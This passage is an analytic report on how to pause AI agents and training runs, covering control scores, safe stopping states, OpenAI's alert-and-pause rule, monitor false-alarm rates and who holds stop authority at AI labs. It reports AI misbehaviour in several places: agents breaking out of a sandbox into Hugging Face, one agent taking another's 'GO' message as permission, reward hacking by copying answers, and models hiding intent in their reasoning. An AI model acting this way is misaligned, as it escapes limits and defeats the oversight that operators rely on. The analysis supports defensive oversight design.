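- what fraction of the group responds to commands and behaves consistently.

The irreversibility budget gives every tool call a score. Reading a database scores 0, because it changes nothing, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores as the agent works, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask for fresh authorisation. A series of small commitments can therefore trigger a pause even if each one looks acceptable on its own.

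The overall control score is the lowest of the six measures:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Sahoo takes the minimum because an average could hide a failure. An agent that understands its orders perfectly but ignores corrections would still have a fairly high average. The minimum then determines the response.

| Control score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues under routine monitoring |
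| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | The operator checks in more often and sends small test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | The agent may take only reversible actions |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | The agent protects itself and holds position; anything else needs explicit permission |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent carries out a prearranged routine, such as returning to base or powering down |

Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions. Below 0.4, for example, it removes tools from the agent rather than instructing the agent not to use them, so the agent cannot reason its way around the restriction.

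Sahoo illustrates the scheme with eight imaginary surveillance drones at a river crossing. After 23 minutes an adversary feeds them false sensor data, three drones wrongly conclude that an important target is nearby, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells them to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the supposed target. The score falls to 0.58, and the whole group is now limited to reversible actions. The commander then resets the drone's assessments based on the false data, and by minute 45 the group is operating normally again without having abandoned its mission.

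The proposal has no field results. Sahoo invented the scenario's numbers and acknowledges that the six measures still need calibration. The thresholds also work badly together in at least one place. Once an agent has spent more than 40% of its irreversibility budget, the fourth measure drops below 0.6 and the agent may take only reversible actions, so it cannot use the rest unless the commander grants more. The drones' final score of 0.86 is also inconsistent with the budget rules, because their budget measure stood at 0.71 after the reset and spending only accumulates. Sahoo allows commanders to replenish a budget, but nobody does so in the scenario.

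An attacker could also exploit an automatic ladder. Sahoo warns that an adversary could feed in false anomalies to push healthy agents into restricted modes, and suggests varying the thresholds and keeping them secret. A company would face a milder version of this problem if users learned what triggered a restriction and arranged their agents' work to avoid it.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for robots, though only in simulation. It tested a control layer that can let a robot continue, pause it, stop it, roll back its action or hand control to a person. In 1,000 randomised trials, when conditions changed during a task, unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases with the layer and 100% without it. The layer detected 61.3% of violations, but this figure mostly reflects the researchers' decision to give the simulated detectors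 an average sensitivity of 60%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a range of interventions helps once a monitor has detected a problem, but it provides little evidence of how often a real monitor would detect one.

### Safe stopping states

A system is in a safe stopping state if it can stay there without the harm growing and someone can later resume or undo the work. Cutting off the agent doesn't always leave the system in such a state. Qin and colleagues point out that robots often cannot pause safely mid-task unless the system preserves its state. Their framework requires each capability to have an advance declaration of whether and how someone can reverse it, and software agents need the same preparation.

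A safety team might stop an agent when it has copied 60% of a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. The new database would be incomplete, the old one may still be receiving orders, and some records may differ between the two. A switch that cuts off the model's output, like OpenAI's Control Room, could make this worse, because a copying script the agent had already started might continue with nobody to handle its errors.

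In a safe stopping state here, the old database would still be authoritative, the current batch of records would be either fully copied or fully undone, and no script would be running. A durable record would show which batches were complete. tianpan.co's *Designing for Partial Completion* (2026) recommends keeping such a record separate from the agent's session. The task's progress has to survive a restart, but the agent's conversation and working memory don't. The agent's designers have to arrange this before the migration begins, and they should leave any irreversible step, such as deleting the old database, until a person has approved it.

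The team must also decide who or what brings the migration to that state. If the agent is only confused, it might finish the current batch under supervision. If the team suspects sabotage, the agent should not process any more records, and a tested script or a database engineer should take over. In an emergency, it may be right to stop everything at once and restore the data from a backup. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* advises companies to write and rehearse manual procedures for continuing an agent's work when it fails. A company that has rehearsed these procedures can stop the agent with less fear of the consequences.

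Agents that depend on one another are harder to pause, because stopping one may leave the others waiting for its work, guessing at the missing result or taking over its task. A stopped agent is also not in a safe state if another agent can start it again. In the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and held back. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and continued.

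Besides stopping the suspect agent, the team would therefore need to close the shared channels and revoke any credentials that agent had passed on. The remaining agents should hold their position, take no irreversible action and accept a restart only from an authenticated human operator. Sahoo proposes sending test commands to find out which agents still respond, isolating those that don't and regrouping the rest. The drones in the scenario have individual irreversibility budgets that add up to 40 but a joint budget of 25, so the group must pause before every drone has used its full budget. It is safer to treat all agents that could have read the same messages as one group. OpenAI's agents were working on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, so a team that stopped only the agents assigned to one task would have missed many of the participants.

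In the last case, the paused model has already produced material for training others. Developers often train a second model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model, a process called distillation. Pausing the teacher leaves its outputs in the second model's training data, and the second model may be learning the behaviour that led to the pause. OpenAI faced a version of this problem in July. According to its technical report, it stopped training and running the model behind the break-in and derivative models on the same day. It now plans alignment evaluations for models that it uses only internally or as teachers.

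A safe stopping state would freeze the teacher's outputs, keep them out of new training sets and pause every run that had used them. Each of those runs would need a saved copy of its model from before the suspect data arrived. Deleting the data afterwards is not enough, because training has already changed the model's weights. The paused model has the same problem. In one of its training tasks, an agent exploited a flaw to copy the reference answer and was rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour. If training resumes from the point at which it stopped, the model's weights will still carry the effect of that reward.

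Going back to an earlier copy wastes the computing power spent since then, and it is possible only if the developer has recorded which outputs went into which training run. Those records also let a safety team pause only the affected descendants. Otherwise, the team would have to stop every model that might have learned from the teacher, which could mean stopping most of the company's research.

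## From a warning to a pause

A pause helps only if someone orders it in time. In August 2026 OpenAI published a procedure for stopping a run after the first sign of trouble, with time limits for the alert and for the human review that follows. OpenAI has since automated parts of it.

### OpenAI's alert-and-pause rule

Suppose a model in training is asked to repair a faulty program but starts trying passwords on an unrelated server. The detectors that inspect its internal activity at every token may pick up something unusual. Because they run all the time, they have to use little computing power, and they take in very little of the context. They pass the case to automated investigators, which are more sophisticated and use more computing power at each higher level. According to OpenAI, the investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat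 safeguards. In this example, they could determine from the full sequence of steps that repairing the program never required the server.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

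| Step | Who or what acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Detectors on the model's internal activity | None stated |
| Investigation and alert | Automated investigators | 30 minutes, as a target |
| Review | Safety, security and research staff | 30 minutes |
| Halt | Control Room, since November 2026 | 35 seconds at most |

Some press accounts made the rule sound stricter than it was. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the teams must pause immediately if they cannot clear the alert, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the run stops. OpenAI wrote that the teams "are expected to pause", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) keeps that wording. The rule is an instruction to staff, and in August OpenAI described no mechanism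 that would stop the run if they did nothing.

In August the monitoring covered all of Astra's tool use, as well as tool use in training and evaluations of other models at Sol's level or above. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left some other tool use unmonitored. Coverage has since grown. A Japanese news report on the November policy, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes monitoring of all frontier-model inference (running a model to produce output) in research and internal deployment.

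OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% overhead, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, an evaluation that used 1,000 hours of chip time would need about 200 more. A spokesperson said that the cost falls on internal research and that customers will not pay for it, according to The Next Web. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so the effect on the company's whole budget is unknown. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of all inference, for example, the overall increase would be 5%.

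That is cheaper than some people had feared. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI paper by researchers from companies, universities and civil society groups, warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents. The paper defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or brings in a person, the option OpenAI's August scheme used.

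### Automatic pauses

People can miss a page or be asleep when it arrives. The safety-case guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September apparently allow for this by having a run pause automatically if an urgent alert goes unacknowledged. The run loses some training time when it pauses, but without the pause a missed page could leave a dangerous agent running all night.

Someone can acknowledge an alert without deciding what to do about it. In a September incident, a person began reviewing an alert within three minutes, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run failed to stop automatically, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A rule that applies only to unacknowledged alerts would not have helped, because somebody had acknowledged this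 one. It would be safer to keep the countdown to a pause running until someone records a decision to continue and the reason for it.

OpenAI now lets software order some pauses. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that every reinforcement learning job with a frontier model runs alongside a monitor, another model that reviews everything the first one does. If a problem is severe enough, the monitoring system can itself send a stop order to Control Room. For example, 日本時事新聞 reports that the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically if it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

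Reaching the internet is a good trigger for an automatic stop because OpenAI trains these models without live internet access, so any connection means containment has failed. Staff can find out why the model connected once it has stopped. Reading an unexpected file is a harder case because there may be a good reason for it, and an automatic stop would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

Monitors can also break down, and a lack of alerts during an outage is not evidence that the agents behaved well. On 16 October three US agencies, including the standards body NIST and the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for AI developers. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity by an agent.

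NDTV reports that OpenAI's Control Room halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a person or a monitor deciding to intervene, and that the company is working to reduce this delay to zero. CIOL notes that OpenAI has released no independent tests of the system under different operating conditions.

### What an agent can do in an hour

As an illustration, take an agent that acts once every 10 seconds. If the alert and the review each take the full 30 minutes and the halt takes 35 seconds, the agent has this many chances to act:

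(1,800 + 1,800 + 35) seconds ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 360 actions

About 180 of these come before the alert, another 180 during the review, and three or four after the stop order. The total excludes anything the agent did before the monitor first detected something, and OpenAI has set no public limit on that. The total also assumes that OpenAI meets its 30-minute target for the alert.

The halt now accounts for little of the delay. Cutting it from 35 seconds to zero would prevent at most four actions, while shortening the review by five minutes would prevent 30. The delay is more serious with larger groups of agents. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI put ten thousand agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At the hypothetical pace of one action every 10 seconds, a group of that size would take about 3.6 million actions before the halt.

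Whether an hour is too long depends on how many steps the agent needs to cause harm. Attacks that need many steps give a safety team time. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, an hour's delay would still have left more than a day before the breach. But an agent can delete a database or transfer money with just one of its 360 actions, and a procedure that includes a half-hour meeting will not prevent that.

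Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it, and across the whole series of steps. OpenAI's alert-and-pause rule suits trouble that builds up over a series of steps. To stop a single irreversible action, a company needs a separate block, such as the classifier in Claude Code that checks each tool call.

A company could also constrain the agent during the review. When the page goes out, software could remove the agent's ability to delete, send or publish anything, but let it keep reading and calculating. The agent would still take its 180 actions while staff investigated, but far fewer of them could do lasting damage. If the alert turned out to be false, little work would be lost.

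### The default to pause

After the 30-minute review, staff may know the alert was false, know it was real, or still be unsure. Almost any sensible procedure gives the same result in the first two cases. The default matters when staff are unsure. That may happen often, because half an hour is a short time to reconstruct a day of an agent's activity.

If a run continues by default, the safety team has to prove that something is wrong in order to stop it. The agent keeps running while they investigate, even if the evidence is worrying. A research team that wants the run to continue has no reason to hurry and may not even need to object. OpenAI's rule reverses the burden of proof by stopping the run unless someone can show that the alert was false. The research team knows the run best and most wants it to continue, so this rule gives them a strong reason to find the explanation quickly and share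 it.

The rule's weak point is the word "conclusively". OpenAI has not explained publicly what evidence meets that standard or who decides if the three teams that receive the page disagree. The deadline could also encourage careless clearances. A tired engineer with two minutes left may accept a plausible explanation about a misconfigured tool, and the record would then show that staff had proved the alert false.

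### When a pause is worth its cost

The comparison that helps a team choose how much to stop also shows why a company might accept a default that stops a lot of harmless work. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, H the harm that a pause would avoid if it is true, and C the cost of pausing. The team pays C whether or not the warning is true. If it continues instead, it loses nothing when the warning is false and H when the warning is true, so its expected loss is p × H. Pausing is the better choice when

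p × H > C

Dividing both sides by H gives the threshold:

p = C / H

The team should pause if the probability of a real attack is above this threshold and continue if it is below. Suppose that halting a training job for several hours costs $200,000 and that a real attack by the agent would do $50 million of damage. The threshold is then 0.4%. A team that was 99% sure the alert was false should still pause, because a 1% chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $500,000. To continue, the team would have to be more than 99.6% sure, which is a high enough standard to make "conclusively" a reasonable word for it.

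The size of H differs greatly between agents. Partnership on AI names three factors that increase the need for reliable detection. The first is the stakes, which are high if an agent can read sensitive financial data or alter critical code. The second is reversibility, since payments, deletions and messages are hard to undo. The third is affordances, the report's term for what an agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing and combining its own tools or remembering things between sessions. An agent that drafts website text with a fixed set of tools raises little concern on any of the three, and a company could reasonably let it keep running after a doubtful alert.

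Partnership on AI lists work in a sandbox as reversible, but this is true only while the sandbox contains the agent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also working in a sandbox, so a team that had used this classification to estimate H would have set H far too low. If the alert is a sign that an agent may be getting out, the team should estimate the harm as if the agent were already outside.

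The threshold for pausing also depends on whose losses the team counts. The research team bears most of the cost of a pause, but outsiders may suffer most of the harm. If the team in the example counted only the 1% of the damage that fell on itself, H would shrink to $500,000 and its threshold would rise from 0.4% to 40%. It could then in good faith ignore a warning that had a one-in-three chance of being true.

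The same rule applies to the half-hour of review. If holding the job for 30 minutes might cost $5,000 and letting the agent run might do $1 million of damage, pausing before investigating is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above 0.5%. OpenAI's August scheme let the activity continue during the review, which makes sense only if staff think that a highest-priority alert is very likely to be false or that little can go wrong in half an hour. Neither assumption seems safe for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, so the later move towards automatic stops is an improvement.

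The calculation is less useful when the possible harm is enormous. If H were $100 billion, the threshold for a $200,000 pause would be two in a million, and the team would have to stop for almost every alert, even from a very poor detector. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small. The rule works better for deciding in advance which kinds of alert should stop which kinds of work.

### Why most alerts are false

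Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts if real trouble is rare. For another invented example, suppose that 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, that the detectors catch 99% of harmful sessions, and that they wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, the detectors will almost certainly catch the one harmful session, but they will also flag about 100 harmless ones. The chance that any given alert is real is therefore about 1%.

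This is why OpenAI and others check in stages. Suppose investigators examine every flagged session, keep 95% of the real cases and clear 99% of the false ones. The table starts with 10 million sessions so that every count is a whole number.

| Point in the process | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detectors | 99 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
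| Still flagged after investigation | 94 | about 100 | about 48% |

By the time the system pages a person, the alert has an almost even chance of being real. Staging also saves computing power. If an investigation used ten times as much compute as the session it examined, investigating every session would multiply total compute by eleven, while investigating only the 0.1% that the detectors flag would add about 1%.

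Investigators are worth having even when the threshold rule would already justify a pause. In the earlier example, the threshold was 0.4% and an alert straight from the detectors has a 1% chance of being real, so without investigators the team should pause for all 10,099 alerts. At $200,000 each, those pauses would cost about $2 billion. With investigators, there would be 194 pauses, costing about $39 million. The investigators would wrongly clear five harmful sessions, at a cost of $250 million, but the company would still save about $1.7 billion. The saving would be smaller if the harm happened quickly, because agents keep acting while the investigators work.

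Two assumptions make the staged system look better than it may be. The first is that the investigators' mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' mistakes. If both mistake the same unusual but innocent behaviour for harm, the second stage will clear fewer false alerts than its accuracy suggests. The second is that the rate of harm is the same everywhere. In a cyberattack evaluation with the safeguards off, 1 session in 100 might involve a serious attempt to break out. The same detectors would then produce about ten true alerts for each false one, and a company could sensibly pause on the detectors' alerts alone.

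### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alerts stop taking them seriously. Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators, or miss critical failures. In the example, if a person spent half an hour on each of the detectors' 10,099 alerts, the reviews would take about two and a half years of full-time work, nearly all of it on sessions where nothing was wrong.

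The usual reply is to have software do the early checking and page people only for the worst cases. After the investigators' stage, 194 alerts remain, or about 97 hours of work. OpenAI's scheme works this way, paging the three teams only when a critical boundary seems to have been crossed. This is a good way to limit the number of alerts, but nobody outside OpenAI can check how well the scheme works because the company has released no figures on false alerts.

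Pausing by default also gives some protection against reviewer fatigue. If a tired reviewer ignores an alert, the agent stays paused, whereas under a default to continue it would keep running. But a reviewer who has seen 50 false alerts in a row may clear the next one after a glance, letting the agent resume. A safety team could test for this by mixing a few staged incidents in with the real alerts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

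### Unnecessary pauses

If the threshold is low, a default to pause will mostly stop innocent work, and researchers may object to this. The calculation already includes these unnecessary pauses. With a threshold of 0.4%, the policy would be worthwhile even if 249 of every 250 pauses were unnecessary. A high share of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that a team pauses too readily.

For its long-running model, OpenAI made unnecessary pauses less disruptive by stopping only one session and letting the user resume it. Control Room could also shorten some reviews. According to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent must now belong to an approved safety case. Reviewers should therefore be able to look up the job's purpose and the risks its owners had considered.

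But a pause can do more harm when pauses are frequent. One halt delays a training team by an afternoon, while daily halts may make the run impossible to finish. Researchers may then press for less sensitive detectors or move their work to wherever monitoring is lighter. C should include these effects. If a company finds its pauses too disruptive, it can look for a smaller unit to stop or a better investigator before raising the threshold, since a higher threshold also lets more real problems through.

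### Reasoning that is harder to read

The investigators depend partly on what a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. The trend is unfavourable, as Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than the older Sol's.

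A decline of this kind would be hard to see in the number of alerts. If the detectors' success rate in the example with 10 million sessions fell from 99% to 80%, they would miss 20 of the 100 harmful sessions instead of one, but the total number of alerts would only drop from about 10,099 to 10,080. To detect the decline, a company has to test the monitors on cases it already knows to be harmful or harmless. The US agencies also recommend this, with both people and AI systems playing the attacker.

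Less readable reasoning would also make alerts harder to clear. If the reasoning no longer explains why an agent opened a file, staff may not be able to show within 30 minutes that it had a good reason, and under the default they should then pause. Pauses would disrupt the research team's work, which gives the team a reason to keep models readable. However, the default applies only after an alert, so it offers no protection if the detectors miss the behaviour.

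Fortune notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's chain of thought does not always show its motives accurately. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knows of the risk and designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. OpenAI's own 2025 research, quoted by The Next Web, found that the technique "can cause a model to hide its intent". Careful training may remove one cause of the problem, but Astra's reasoning became less informative even though its developer already knew of the problem.

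A stronger reply is that the August system uses the model's internal activity and the agent's actions as well as written reasoning. A model that writes nothing about its plan to copy a password file still has to open the file. But actions are often ambiguous without the reasoning behind them, so investigators who had only the actions would probably raise more false alerts, miss more real cases, or both.

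OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. These evaluations would give it more protection if it decided in advance what would happen after a poor result. For example, a model that fell below a minimum score could lose access to its tools, or its training could pause, until the monitors had improved enough to oversee it. A company that would stop its agents when a monitor goes offline has the same reason to stop them when the monitor is running but can no longer detect what they are doing.

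## Who may pause and who may overrule a pause

A rule about when to pause works only if someone has the authority to apply it and others can't quietly reverse that person's decision. Company policies often fail to distinguish four separate powers: recommending a pause, ordering one, overruling one and permitting a restart.

Suppose a safety researcher notices late at night that an agent in a training run is collecting passwords it doesn't need. If she can only recommend a pause, she writes to the head of the run, and the agent continues while he decides. If she can order a pause, the run stops and they argue afterwards. If he can overrule her on his own, he can cancel the pause as soon as he sees her message. If he can't overrule her but can permit a restart, he may get the same result the next morning by declaring the problem fixed.

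With only the first power, she has no stop authority, because the run stops only if the person in charge of it agrees. This can be hard to see in a company whose leaders usually take their safety team's advice. The difference matters when they disagree. A long record of accepted advice is poor evidence of what leaders would do then, since the team may stop recommending things it expects them to refuse.

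Overruling a decision can remove a protection, as when a chief executive cancels a pause, or add one, as when a board cancels a decision to continue. A policy that lets a senior body "reverse decisions" usually grants both powers.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reads the company's test results, makes recommendations. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 leaves all final decisions to "leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership may reject the group's advice and accept the remaining risk. It may also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair.

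The group itself approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could occur and decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model. Its requests for deeper testing may also delay a launch. But if a severe risk develops suddenly, the group's chair is supposed to coordinate with leadership on the immediate response, so even in an emergency the framework does not let the group stop anything on its own.

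The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, according to the company's update on voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. This power to overrule works slowly, because a board committee is unlikely to meet in the hour that may pass between a first warning and a halt. The committee also has to know about the problem, and it depends largely on leadership for information.

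OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for response teams that investigate safety incidents and, where necessary, act to contain them. This seems to include the power to order a pause, but the document doesn't specify who leads the teams or whether they need anyone's consent. The framework also gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of systemic risk for the purposes of EU law.

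In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most serious risks from its strongest models, and divided the work among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian technology site iXBT in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The assessments continue, but no single team is now responsible for them. Moving specialists closer to the systems they assess could speed up their warnings. It could also leave those warnings with managers who have other priorities, and with nobody whose main job is to follow up on them.

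### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer together decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether its safeguards are good enough for training or deployment to proceed. Before going ahead, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which can choose a majority of the company's directors. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

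The officer's approval carries more weight than the Safety Advisory Group's advice because the policy requires that approval. The trust has much less power over a particular pause. It can change who sits on the board, which may affect how the company behaves over several years, but the policy gives it no way to stop a training run immediately. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, changed the conditions under which Anthropic would pause, so the table below labels the decision procedure it shows as the one from 2025.

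Under the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan goes for review and approval to corporate bodies such as the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) A council that must approve a plan can presumably delay it. The framework doesn't specify what happens if the councils disagree, or who stops a model that misbehaves before there is a plan to approve.

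| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Google DeepMind (framework of February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a pause | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Not stated |
| Order a pause | Chief executive or a delegate; on-call teams after the most serious alerts | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Not stated; councils approve the response plan |
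| Overrule a pause | The board may reverse leadership's decisions; not stated for pauses by on-call teams | Not stated | Not stated |
| Permit a restart | Not stated | Not stated as a separate power | Not stated |

The last row is the emptiest. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a condition for lifting the halt that follows a Critical rating, but doesn't name anyone to decide whether the condition has been met. By default that decision would fall to leadership, which makes all final decisions and also wants the model finished.

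A laboratory that doesn't publish who can stop a run may still have a detailed internal rota of people who can do so, which it may keep private for security reasons. But staff who have never been told about their authority are unlikely to use it, and outsiders can't hold a company to a rule they haven't seen.

### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

Other AI companies also leave these questions open, not only the three laboratories. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

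The study used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the best possible standard). Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones. One researcher initially scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

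| Company | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 22% | 18% |
| Naver | 17% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 18% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, the widest gap of any group of criteria. Companies therefore can't easily claim that nobody knows how to write such rules, though they might claim this about estimating risk, which is harder and where the best practices combined would score only 28%. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

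The scores are based on companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more in private than it publishes, or less than it promises. They cite xAI as an example of doing less than promised. It released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a process without testing whether it works. Scoring took judgement, and other assessors reached different rankings. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead because Meta's written commitments were more explicit. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, which came second on governance, write its framework.

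The governance score is a rough guide to stop authority. It combines decision-making with audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, so a company could score well without giving anyone below the chief executive the power to stop a run. It is also partly out of date, since the study scored Anthropic's version 2.2 rather than its replacement.

### Vetoes over training runs

OpenAI went further in its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases, under which several senior managers should review the safety case for a frontier reinforcement learning run and each should have the right to veto the run. IT之家 lists the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The head of safety would be able to block a run without having to persuade anyone, which is a large change from the 2025 framework.

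The guidelines cover training by reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI presents them as current best practices that it expects to revise. It is unclear whether the chief executive could override a veto. The 2025 framework gives the chief executive all final decisions, but OpenAI wrote it mainly for deployments.

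Reviewers who can veto a safety case judge a document, and their veto can also keep a run from going ahead. Stopping a run already under way, at any hour, is a separate power. If the run starts to go wrong, the people who receive the alert need their own authority to stop it, which OpenAI's 30-minute rule for on-call staff is meant to give them. A company with vetoes but no such rule would review training runs better before they started, but would have little more control over the running system.

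Two of the three listed reviewers also have reasons to want the run to succeed. A research head wants results, and a chief scientist is responsible for the company's scientific progress. Their vetoes are still useful because they may understand a technical danger better than anyone, but having three reviewers is less of a check on ambition than it appears. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the people with vetoes aren't all at one level of management. Technical staff are often the first to see something odd in a run, and they have less invested in the company's promises to investors.

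*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier essay on the forum LessWrong, proposed that four groups should each have to approve a risky deployment or continued development past a checkpoint. Each group would also have a "big red button" to order an immediate halt in an emergency, until people had time to consider the matter properly. The essay predicts that ordinary disagreements would not lead to vetoes. It compares a system without veto power to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not prevent.

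### One decider, a majority or individual vetoes

Any rule for combining reviewers' judgements can fail by letting a dangerous run continue or by stopping a safe one. In a hypothetical example, three reviewers each recognise a dangerous run 80% of the time and object to a safe run 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

With individual vetoes, a dangerous run continues only if all three miss the danger, and a safe run continues only if none of them objects:

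chance of missing a dangerous run = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

chance of stopping a safe run = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

Under majority rule, at least two of the three have to make the same mistake.

| Rule | Dangerous runs that continue | Safe runs that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Veto for each of three | 0.8% | 27.1% |

A majority makes fewer errors of both kinds than one person does. Vetoes reduce missed dangers much further, but cause nearly ten times as many unnecessary stops as a majority. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. Using the earlier example's figures of $200,000 for an unnecessary stop and $50 million for a missed danger, a single decider's mistakes over 1,000 runs, 10 of them dangerous, would cost about $120 million. Mistakes under a majority or under vetoes would cost about $58 million.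 If 20 of the runs were dangerous, vetoes would be clearly better, with mistakes costing about $61 million compared with $109 million for a majority.

Vetoes suit work where trouble is fairly likely or would be very damaging, such as training a new frontier model with access to tools. For a routine run of a well-understood model, they would mostly cause delay. Adding veto holders, as thezvi proposes, would stop more dangerous runs but also more safe ones. Six reviewers of the same quality would stop nearly half of all safe runs.

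Assuming that reviewers judge independently makes the two group rules look better than they are. All three reviewers read a safety case prepared by the run's own team, and if the team has overlooked a route to the internet, the reviewers may all overlook it too. If the reviewers always agree, three people with vetoes are no better than one. Reviewers may also become less careful because each expects the others to catch any problem. A company can regain some of the advantage by giving the head of safety separate evidence, such as the raw monitoring records or a test by people outside the project. thezvi's summary of the guidelines also includes dissents and pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. These would help reviewers to disagree before they all settle on one view.

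Letting one person decide is fast and makes clear who is responsible. During an incident, a vote would take longer than many attacks. That person need not be the chief executive. If any one of several on-call engineers can order a short pause, the company gets both the speed of a single decider and the caution of individual vetoes. Unnecessary pauses are tolerable because each is brief and reversible. The company could then require several people to agree before a long pause ends, when there is more time.

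### Making owners answer for the run

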